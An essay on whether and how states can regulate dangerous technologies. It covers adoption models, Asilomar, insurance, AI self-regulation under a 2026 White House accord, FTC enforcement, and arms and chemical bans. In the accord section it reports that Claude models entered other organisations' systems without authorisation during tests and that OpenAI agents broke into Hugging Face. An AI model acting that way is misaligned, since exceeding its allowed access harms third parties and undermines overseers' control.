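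*B* − *A* > *hs* × [*A*/(*r* − *a*) + (*d* − 1)*B*/(*r* − *b*)]

*A* and *B* are the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which they grow. After a disaster, the damage each year is *d* times *B*. The current chance per year of the disaster is *h*, and the chance that the sector could not switch back is *s*. The discount rate, *r*, measures how much less society values output the later it comes. The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The brackets contain what it would lose if it could never switch back, which is the old output it gave up plus the amount by which the damage exceeds its new output.

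Over time *h* falls and *B* pulls ahead of *A*, so the condition becomes easier to meet. Sectors meet it in order of how much damage a disaster would do, starting with the least, so the best path is gradual. If every sector switched at once and the disaster came, in the example half of them would be stuck. A gradual path exposes few sectors while the risk is still high. Adoption typically starts slowly and accelerates once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

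Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-growing technology should sometimes be adopted more slowly. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best path takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every sector. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it takes almost 60. This is because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities, and because a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

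At the example's 4% discount rate, the formula gives damage that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology a present value of $71 in the slower case and $500 in the faster one. But the effect depends heavily on the discount rate. At 6%, with everything else unchanged, full adoption comes after about 31 years for the slower technology and about 24 for the faster one, which reverses the order. Regulators should know that fast progress can require delay, but this is not a general rule.

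In this model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform would be among the first to adopt when it should be among the last.

A tax can correct this if the government sets it separately for each sector, at the expected damage that the sector's companies would not bear. A single tax for all sectors helps by delaying adoption, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. It restores the best path only if the technology is most dangerous to companies in the same sectors where it is most dangerous to society. Otherwise, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which the less dangerous sectors choose freely and the government keeps the technology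 out of the others until a set date. They prove that some such policy always improves on leaving companies alone, and that combining it with a tax works better still. The EU AI Act's stricter duties for "high-risk" uses follow a similar logic.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The damage in a sector is greater than everything the new technology produces there. When the damage is smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption.
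- Society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. If people learned about the dangers mainly by using it, some early adoption would be worth more.
- Society does not mind risk as such and cares only about averages. Acemoglu and Lensman leave greater caution to later work.
- Nobody can prevent misuse directly. If regulators could, faster adoption might be best.

The model also omits two risks that matter for the argument about AGI. It has a single economy, so no foreign rival gains while the government waits. Harm comes from sectors that decide whether to adopt a product, which the government can tax or restrict, rather than from a lone attacker who downloads an AI system. The model therefore supports premise 4 better for commercial uses of AI than for deliberate mass harm. It also assumes a well-informed government that wants the best for society, so it shows what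 regulation could achieve rather than what a real government will do.

### Scientists' restraint at Asilomar

The best-known case of scientists restraining themselves concerns recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should happen next.

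The participants recommended that most of the research resume under precautions that matched the risk of each experiment, but that the most dangerous experiments wait. The precautions included physical containment, with sealed cabinets and special laboratories, and biological containment, with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

Scientists stopped the experiments within months of noticing the danger, before anyone had been hurt and without a law requiring it, and they kept to the pause. They also knew which experiments to worry about, which few legislators would have known.

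But the state took over quickly. In June 1976, sixteen months after the meeting, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on the recommendations and made them a condition of its grants. Even without a law, this gave the state power over university laboratories, which could hardly continue without federal grants. Congress considered several bills in the next two years but passed none, so private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

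Conditions in 1975 also favoured restraint. The field was small, its leaders knew one another, most of them depended on public money, and hardly anyone was yet making a profit. Restraint became harder once there was a prize to win. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the results once they realised the mistake.

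The organisers also left out biological weapons, so Asilomar addressed accidents by well-meaning scientists, not misuse. Later experience suggested the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines from the late 1970s. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can act faster than a legislature, but it is little evidence of whether they would keep to a pause that cost them a lot of money.

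### Insurance

An insurer has to pay for accidents, so it has a reason to prevent them. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured at a time when boilers often exploded. An insurer can charge careless customers more, refuse to cover the worst, and change its terms every year without asking a legislature.

Insurance works best for accidents that are frequent enough for an insurer to calculate the odds and small enough for it to pay. Neither was true of nuclear power in the 1950s. American insurers together were willing to cover about $60 million per reactor, far less than a bad accident might cost. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised up to $500 million of public money on top of the private insurance and limited the industry's liability to the combined amount.

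An engineered pandemic would be worse for an insurer than a reactor accident, because claims would come from everywhere at once. A policy that pays up to a fixed sum also leaves the company indifferent to any harm beyond that sum, as in the example of the company with $200 million. Insurance against harm to others depends on the state, since a company buys it only because a court could order it to pay. For AI, insurance may become a useful addition to liability law, particularly for ordinary accidents, but it probably could not replace that law.

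### Self-regulation and the White House Accord

Self-regulation by companies is the most important private alternative to state regulation today, because the US government has chosen it for advanced AI. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official term for AI. The leaders of Microsoft, Amazon, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

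The accord followed a series of safety failures. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during tests, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep it from hacking into systems.
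2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement and receives the auditors' reports.

This design is sensible because each layer checks the one before it. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalty for a company that leaves out a layer and creates no body to find out whether one has. It also does not require companies to publish the auditors' findings.

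In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, examines the accord's wording. By law, an agreement between CFIUS and a company must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The official writes that a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement because nobody can prove that a company has broken a promise worded that way. The accord introduces its four layers with these words, and the companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards. The official considers the accord less detailed than the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023. Seven companies made such commitments in July and, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris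 Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), eight more did in September.

There is still a good case for self-regulation, first because it is fast. CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI* reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the accord needed neither new legislation nor an international agreement "that could take years". Companies' engineers also see a model during training, months before any regulator does, and know which tests would reveal a dangerous ability. And companies can change their rules as soon as the technology changes, whereas a statute may keep requiring a test long after it has become useless.

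Companies also have some reason of their own to be careful. "Safety is how trust is earned," said Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as quoted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a significant positive step". In *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety*, the blogger thezvi, who is usually critical of the administration's AI policy, counted it as some actual progress.

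Huang's point holds for harm to customers, who can go elsewhere, but it is much weaker for harm to outsiders. A model that breaks into a stranger's computers may still be the best product for its customers. A careful company also risks losing business to a less careful one. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety before their share price. Basu notes that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

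Several company leaders apparently agree that voluntary measures are not enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but called it only "a start". By mid-September he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all called for more government oversight, according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that Trump signed an order in June suggesting that companies let the government review their latest models for 30 days before release, and that OpenAI recommended making such reviews mandatory. A mandatory rule appeals to a careful company because its rivals must bear the same burden. It may also keep out smaller competitors, so a company's support does not prove that the rule is good for anyone else.

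On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a binding alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. A single objection defeats such a request, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

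According to Roll Call, the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. The largest developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the growing number of differing state laws, and said he was working on his own bill about catastrophic risks. One member can easily stop a bill on this fast route, and the Senate never voted on the merits, so the bill's failure does not show that most senators opposed it.

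### Consumer protection as a way to enforce promises

Even a voluntary promise can have legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If a company tells the public that independent auditors check its models, and none do, the FTC could treat the statement as deception. The agency has long enforced companies' privacy policies this way. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken an earlier FTC privacy order.

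The accord may contain enough for such a case. Besides the "should", its signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A lawyer could argue that this is a promise to the public. The other side could reply that a commitment to "robust" controls is too vague to be false.

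On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. It asked for documents about the safety incidents, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, which would matter in a deception case. It also plans to question top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes an inquiry into potential violations, and the agency has not accused either company of breaking the law.

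Enforcement of this kind has several weaknesses as a substitute for regulation. It comes after the harm, and it punishes companies for breaking promises rather than for being dangerous, so a company can reduce its risk of punishment by promising less. The people a rogue model harms are also often not the ones who relied on the promise. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face would have been no safer if OpenAI had described its safeguards to its customers more accurately.

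The ban on unfair practices could cover more cases because it does not require a false statement. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that consumer protection liability extends to the actions of autonomous AI agents, though criminal hacking laws may not. But Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, took a narrow view of unfairness in 2024, when he dissented from the agency's decision to penalise Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. He argued that the law requires proof of a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. He also warned against punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool, which is the kind of case premise 4 is about.

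Government policy has further limited FTC enforcement against AI companies. In his 2025 AI Action Plan, Trump told the FTC to avoid theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the agency has since cut back enforcement over what AI products can do, but still pursues companies that make false claims about them.

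If the FTC enforced the accord, the state would supply the penalty that the accord lacks. Trump made a similar point in defending self-regulation, saying that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that". Private rules can be quicker and better informed than public ones, but so far their supporters have relied on the state to deal with anyone who ignores them. The White House has set up a task force, with Ferguson as a vice chair, to consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, and it is due to report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

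## Which technologies regulation has held back

Premise 5 is that state regulation only partly works. Seven well-known cases support it, though regulation worked much better in some than in others. Governments have phased out almost all chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, yet hundreds of millions of people still take illegal drugs.

### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these members do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants. Exporting countries restrict sales of equipment for making bomb material. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan into giving up weapons programmes.

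President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. Kennedy's number was a guess, and some of those countries might never have built a bomb even without the treaty, so the difference does not measure what the treaty achieved. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the nine countries held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, compared with a world total of about 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

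Governments could control nuclear weapons mainly because building a bomb requires so much industry. Sandberg observes in *Differential Technology Development* that governments failed to keep the general "nuclear secrets" secret but could restrict access to raw materials, processes and key components. He thinks political pressure has done more than legal restrictions to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

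The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not bind states that stay outside it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty also has not made the nuclear powers disarm. New START, the last agreement that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. That May, the treaty's members failed for the third review conference in a row to agree on a final document. SIPRI expects the number of warheads worldwide to start rising again.

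### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. The United States destroyed its last declared munition on 7 July 2023. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared (OPCW, 2023). Only four countries had not joined.

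The inspectors did much less well with weapons that a member had not declared. Syria joined in 2013, and within a year the OPCW had verified the destruction of the country's declared stockpile. But President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* recounts. Inspectors got proper access only after he fell from power in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW has reason to believe there were another 100, AP (2026) reports.

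Russia is a member too. In November 2026 the British government accused it of using riot-control agents against Ukrainian forces and of poisoning people with the nerve agent Novichok in 2018 and 2020. The ban is under greater pressure than at any time since countries signed the convention, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. The OPCW is also running out of money because members, particularly the United States, have paid their dues late.

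Private groups have seldom used such weapons. The worst attack came in March 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed at least 13 people. The cult had money, trained chemists and its own factory, but its sarin was still impure.

### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon renounced offensive biological weapons in November 1969. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Britain's draft included verification and a ban on weapons research. American and Soviet negotiators deleted both, according to slides from CISSM (2013), a University of Maryland research centre.

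The Soviet Union signed the convention while expanding its own programme. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the government decided around 1971 to use the new techniques of genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war. In 1973 it founded Biopreparat, a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines that served as a cover for the work. According to FAS's *Biopreparat*, it had about forty research and production facilities. Only 30 of the 4,200 staff at Vector, a virus institute, were cleared to know that the work was offensive.

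The Soviet biological weapons programme went on for some 20 years after Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged air filter and did not replace it, and anthrax spores drifted over part of the city. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites Soviet reports of 96 cases and 66 deaths. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials complained repeatedly but could not inspect the site. The West learned the extent of the programme only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but Russia now denies that an offensive programme ever existed.

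One reason for the Soviet biological weapons programme was that it brought in money for science. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who persuaded the leadership to start it, reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Another reason was the suspicion that the United States was secretly doing the same work, which is what the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists. An American deception operation in the late 1960s may have reinforced this belief, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the standard history by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas. Inspections could have exposed the Soviet violation and helped the United States to prove that it had stopped its own weapons work.

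In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on verification, so the convention still has no inspectors. The convention has probably had some effect anyway. No country openly has a biological weapons programme, and Sandberg thinks the strong taboo has reduced the number of secret ones, at least for now. But since it took a defector to reveal the largest programme in history, the absence of known programmes is weak evidence that none exist.

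### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In the upper atmosphere they destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol, adopted in 1987, set a timetable for ending CFC production, and every country has since ratified it. Governments enforce it with production quotas and import licences. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and a fund helps poorer countries switch.

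The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) says that countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). If present policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic and 2040 over most of the world (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the treaty's effect because weather changes it so much. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because the ring of winds that isolates the Antarctic air was unusually strong. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research team, estimates in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if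 the air had contained as much of these chemicals as in 2000.

Some manufacturers cheated. The amount of CFC-11 in the air fell steadily from 2002 to 2012. The decline then slowed by about half, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists announced the discrepancy in 2018. A year later, according to UNEP, measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan showed that at least 40% to 60% of the emissions came from eastern China. The Daily Star's *Illegal ozone-depleting gases traced to China* reported that annual emissions from the north-east of the country had risen by about 7,000 tonnes since 2013.

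According to the environmental campaign group EIA (2021), China then sent inspectors to factories, found 16 enterprises using CFC-11 illegally, and installed monitors at the plants that make a key ingredient. Global CFC-11 emissions dropped sharply between 2018 and 2019. Regulators could detect this cheating from hundreds of kilometres away, which they cannot do with a germ laboratory.

The protocol also has a loophole. It exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because its drafters assumed that only 0.5% would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that far more than that escapes.

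### Encryption, drugs and cloning

Encryption software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. Companies could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one in eight days by using borrowed computers to try possible values. The American version of the Netscape web browser used 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many possible values.

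The controls could not keep strong encryption inside the country. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books, and readers abroad could scan it. The government abandoned most of the controls in January 2000. According to Sandberg, the controls failed because algorithms and code are portable and because trade on the internet was growing.

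For several years the rule did leave ordinary foreign customers with weaker software, since Netscape obeyed the law. But the criminals the government was worried about could easily get PGP. The rule was still weakening security in 2015, when researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old export keys and that attackers could exploit this to read supposedly secure traffic.

Three United Nations conventions since 1961 and an enormous police effort have targeted recreational drugs. The UN drugs office estimated that 316 million people still used them in 2023, not counting alcohol and tobacco. Sandberg notes that smugglers and illegal chemists kept innovating, with new ways of making fentanyl and "designer" drugs that fall outside the legal definitions. Meanwhile the bans drastically reduced scientific research on these drugs. He concludes that research and business are more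 sensitive to bans than the technology itself, because scientists work openly and want grants, whereas drug dealers are already breaking the law.

Regulators have had more success with drugs that few factories could make. Methaqualone (Quaaludes) was hard for amateurs to produce, so smugglers depended on powder from a few legitimate plants. In the early 1980s, American officials persuaded the governments of the producing countries to cut off the supply, and the drug largely disappeared from the United States.

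Human reproductive cloning would produce a child with the same nuclear DNA as an existing person. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, most countries condemned or banned reproductive cloning in humans. Britain, for example, passed a law in 2001 with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. The United States has no federal ban, and the UN's 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding. Even so, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

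Sandberg thinks the restriction succeeded because very few people want cloning. Technical difficulty probably helped too. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They got two healthy babies from 79 embryos. A doctor with that success rate would have trouble finding volunteers even where cloning is legal.

### Conditions for a successful ban

From these and other cases, Sandberg derives three conditions under which bans can work:

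1. The technology needs infrastructure that is large, expensive and visible, or its use is obvious.
2. Nobody wants the technology, or only a few people do.
3. There is a single point of decision and enforcement.

Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved. He adds that "none of the bans have been watertight."

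| Case | Large, visible infrastructure | Weak demand | Single point of decision and enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | In most states | Partly; inspectors, export controls and pressure from great powers | Nine nuclear states |
| Chemical weapons | For large stocks only | In most states | Largely; one inspectorate, but with weak penalties | Members destroyed all declared stocks; Syria and others cheated |
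| Biological weapons | No; plants resemble vaccine factories | In most states, but not in the Soviet Union | No | No open programmes; a huge secret one for some 20 years |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes; emissions also show up in the air | Yes, once substitutes existed | Largely; one protocol that every country has joined | 99% phased out |
| Strong encryption | No | No | In the United States only | Most controls gone by 2000 |
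| Recreational drugs | Rarely | No | No | Hundreds of millions of users |
| Reproductive cloning | No | Yes | No; separate national laws | No confirmed case |

Weak demand seems to matter most. It was the only condition that cloning met, and the ban on cloning has held so far. Encryption had a single regulator in the United States, but this was useless once anyone abroad could copy the software. But a few eager users may be enough to defeat a ban. Most governments did not want biological weapons, yet one that did built the largest programme ever.

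Governments can also restrict the use of a technology by regulating something outside it, such as payments. In 2006 the United States barred banks and card companies from processing payments to illegal gambling sites. People could still get around the law, but according to Sandberg it kept an online gambling market aimed at Americans from growing.

Suleyman proposes nine questions about a technology, six of which largely match Sandberg's first two conditions. Three concern how easy the technology is to monitor: whether it is moving "from atoms toward bits", whether its price and complexity are falling, and whether scarce materials, machines or skills constrain it. Three concern demand: how many uses it has, whether safe alternatives exist, and whether it gives a state a large strategic advantage. CFCs were easier to ban because cheap, safer substitutes existed for use in refrigeration, and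 chemical weapons were easier to ban because they bring limited advantages.

Suleyman's last three questions are whether a small actor can hurt a large one, whether the technology can operate without human oversight, and whether it favours attack over defence. These mainly concern the damage if control fails, so a technology might be easy to ban and still score badly on them. The list has no question about who decides and enforces, although he discusses elsewhere how hard it is for countries to coordinate.

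AGI and genetic engineering would be hard to contain by most of these tests, since both have many uses and offer large advantages to whoever leads. Suleyman thinks containment is somewhat easier in the near term because the chip industry is highly concentrated and few people are skilled in synthetic biology. But the shortage of skilled people would matter less if AI supplied the skills.

The table fits Sandberg's conditions well partly because he derived them from the same cases. Seven cases are also too few to show how much each condition contributes. All seven are famous, and people remember dramatic failures and celebrated treaties better than rules that quietly worked. Few people have heard of the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which countries adopted before any army had used such weapons. The sample also leaves out violations that nobody has discovered, which could be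 the most serious failures. It is therefore unclear whether a complete list would make regulation look better or worse.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In the early years of a technology, nobody knows enough about its harms to write good rules. By the time the harms are clear, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist control. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980.

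Manufacturers started selling CFCs around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not identify the threat to the ozone layer until 1974, when a large industry already relied on the gases. Governments took another 13 years to agree on the Montreal Protocol.

But governments did agree on it, and it worked. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, concludes that history clearly refutes the extreme form of the dilemma, in which adequate control is impossible. It separates the two things a regulator needs, knowledge of the risk and the ability to control it, and finds three kinds of risk that societies have managed fairly well:

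- Some new technologies do harm in familiar ways. A new engine may be unlike any earlier one, but chemists already know what its exhaust gases do.
- Some systems have precaution built into them. Nobody can calculate every way in which a nuclear reactor might fail, but a few competent organisations run the reactors and can install several independent layers of protection.
- Some risks come from scientific research itself. Knowledge of these is very poor, but control is strong because governments pay for much of the work and can suspend it. The US government, for example, stopped funding experiments that aimed to make deadly flu viruses spread between mammals while experts assessed the risk.

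It also finds three kinds of harm that have been difficult to regulate: harm through a newly discovered mechanism, such as the damage from CFCs; harm that depends heavily on how people respond to a technology, as with smartphones and teenagers; and harm from capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. AGI would fit the last description almost by definition, since it could help with nearly any task. Engineered microbes are a mixed case, because governments can control much of the research through funding, but not the work of someone who needs no grant.

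Even in the successful cases, regulation usually came late. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before governments made manufacturers clean them up. By the article's standard, this pattern counts as a success only if nature doesn't collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Regulators had decades to respond to air pollution and ozone depletion. They might have only weeks to respond to a contagious engineered virus, and its release could be the first clear proof of the danger. For such a risk, regulators have to act on forecasts and laboratory tests, although they will sometimes restrict things that would have proved harmless.

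### When a penalty deters

A second general cause of failure is weak deterrence. In the standard economic model, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, a rule deters someone who weighs costs and benefits when:

*q* × *F* > *G*

Here *q* is the chance that the authorities detect and punish the violation, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is the offender's gain from it.

Suppose a company would gain $10 million by breaking a safety rule. A $1 million fine won't deter it, because even if it is certain to be fined, it comes out $9 million ahead. If the penalty is the loss of a business worth $500 million, the company obeys once the chance of detection exceeds 2%, because the expected penalty is then more than $10 million.

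A regulator can therefore raise either the penalty or the chance of detection. The penalty can't exceed what the company owns, so with a business worth $20 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50% to deter cheating. Detection can be improved until it is certain, and the CFC-11 case suggests that improving it can be effective. Emissions had dropped by 2019, after scientists exposed the cheating and inspectors visited the factories, but China was still only proposing stronger fines in 2021.

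Governments that break treaties often have little to fear. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for about 18 years, so *q* was low. When Britain and the United States confronted Moscow in May 1990, they asked to settle the matter quietly, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev, so *F* was also low. Syria lost its vote at the OPCW, a trivial penalty for a ruler who believes he is fighting for survival.

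The condition fails for people who do not mind being punished, because *F* is the penalty as the offender sees it. A prison sentence does not deter an attacker who expects to die, so *F* is zero and any gain outweighs *q* × *F*, even when detection is certain. For someone who feels sure of escaping, *q* is zero, so longer sentences will not deter that person either.

The state then has to make the attempt fail. Suppose such people make ten attempts in a decade and half of them succeed. If controls on materials cut the success rate to 5%, the expected number of successful attacks falls from five per decade to one every two decades, even though the attackers are just as determined.

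Deterrence can still help indirectly, by influencing people the attacker needs. A supplier of laboratory equipment has a business to lose, so a law that makes it check its customers can work even if the customers don't fear punishment. This is another reason choke points are valuable. The US rule on gambling payments worked the same way, through banks that had too much to lose by breaking it. With encryption, there was no comparable intermediary to threaten, because anyone who had the program could give away a copy.

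### Slowing a technology without a police state

Some writers conclude from such failures that governments could stop AI for good only with a worldwide police state. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that they are wrong, because ordinary, imperfect regulation has held back several technologies for decades while the rest of society carried on as before.

Its main example is American nuclear power. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that reactors would produce 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which began work in 1975, then kept tightening its requirements until new plants became uneconomic. No plant begun after 1978 was finished until 2023, and the nuclear share has stayed at about 20% since the late 1980s. This happened while the economy grew and other industries continued to innovate, and it did not take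 a war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship. Regulation was not the only cause, since demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected.

AI Impacts gives other examples. Opposition from scientists and activists has kept researchers from doing even small experiments in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, although no law specifically forbids such experiments. Rules have almost eliminated trials in which doctors deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. Even nuclear weapons are an example, since the most powerful test took place in 1961, and the arsenals of India, Pakistan and North Korea resemble those the superpowers had in the 1940s and 1950s.

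The proposed explanation is that most innovation in a field happens in one or a few cities. These clusters need skilled people, capital and the rule of law, so if one country's regulations destroy a cluster, it does not simply move elsewhere. Copying is much easier than inventing, because the copier already knows that the technology works and can study its design. AI Impacts concludes that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent proliferation.

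Nuclear power is good evidence against the claim that only a police state could slow a technology. But it met all three of Sandberg's conditions: reactors are enormous, coal and gas can replace them, and a single agency licensed them. AI Impacts replies that AI has similar weak points, since training a leading model takes a lot of hardware and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. It also expects a long pause to slow the algorithmic improvements that make AI cheaper, because money and talent would go elsewhere.

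That reply concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet. It does not help with the proliferation of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The example of nuclear power is therefore a stronger argument for regulating the most advanced developers than for trying to take existing capabilities away from individuals.

Holding a technology back can also do harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010. The Chernobyl disaster, by far the worst accident at a nuclear power station, killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may eventually cause some 4,000 deaths from cancer. Strict rules on reactors probably caused deaths where they kept coal plants running. A regulator who aims to limit harm has to count the harm from whatever people use instead.

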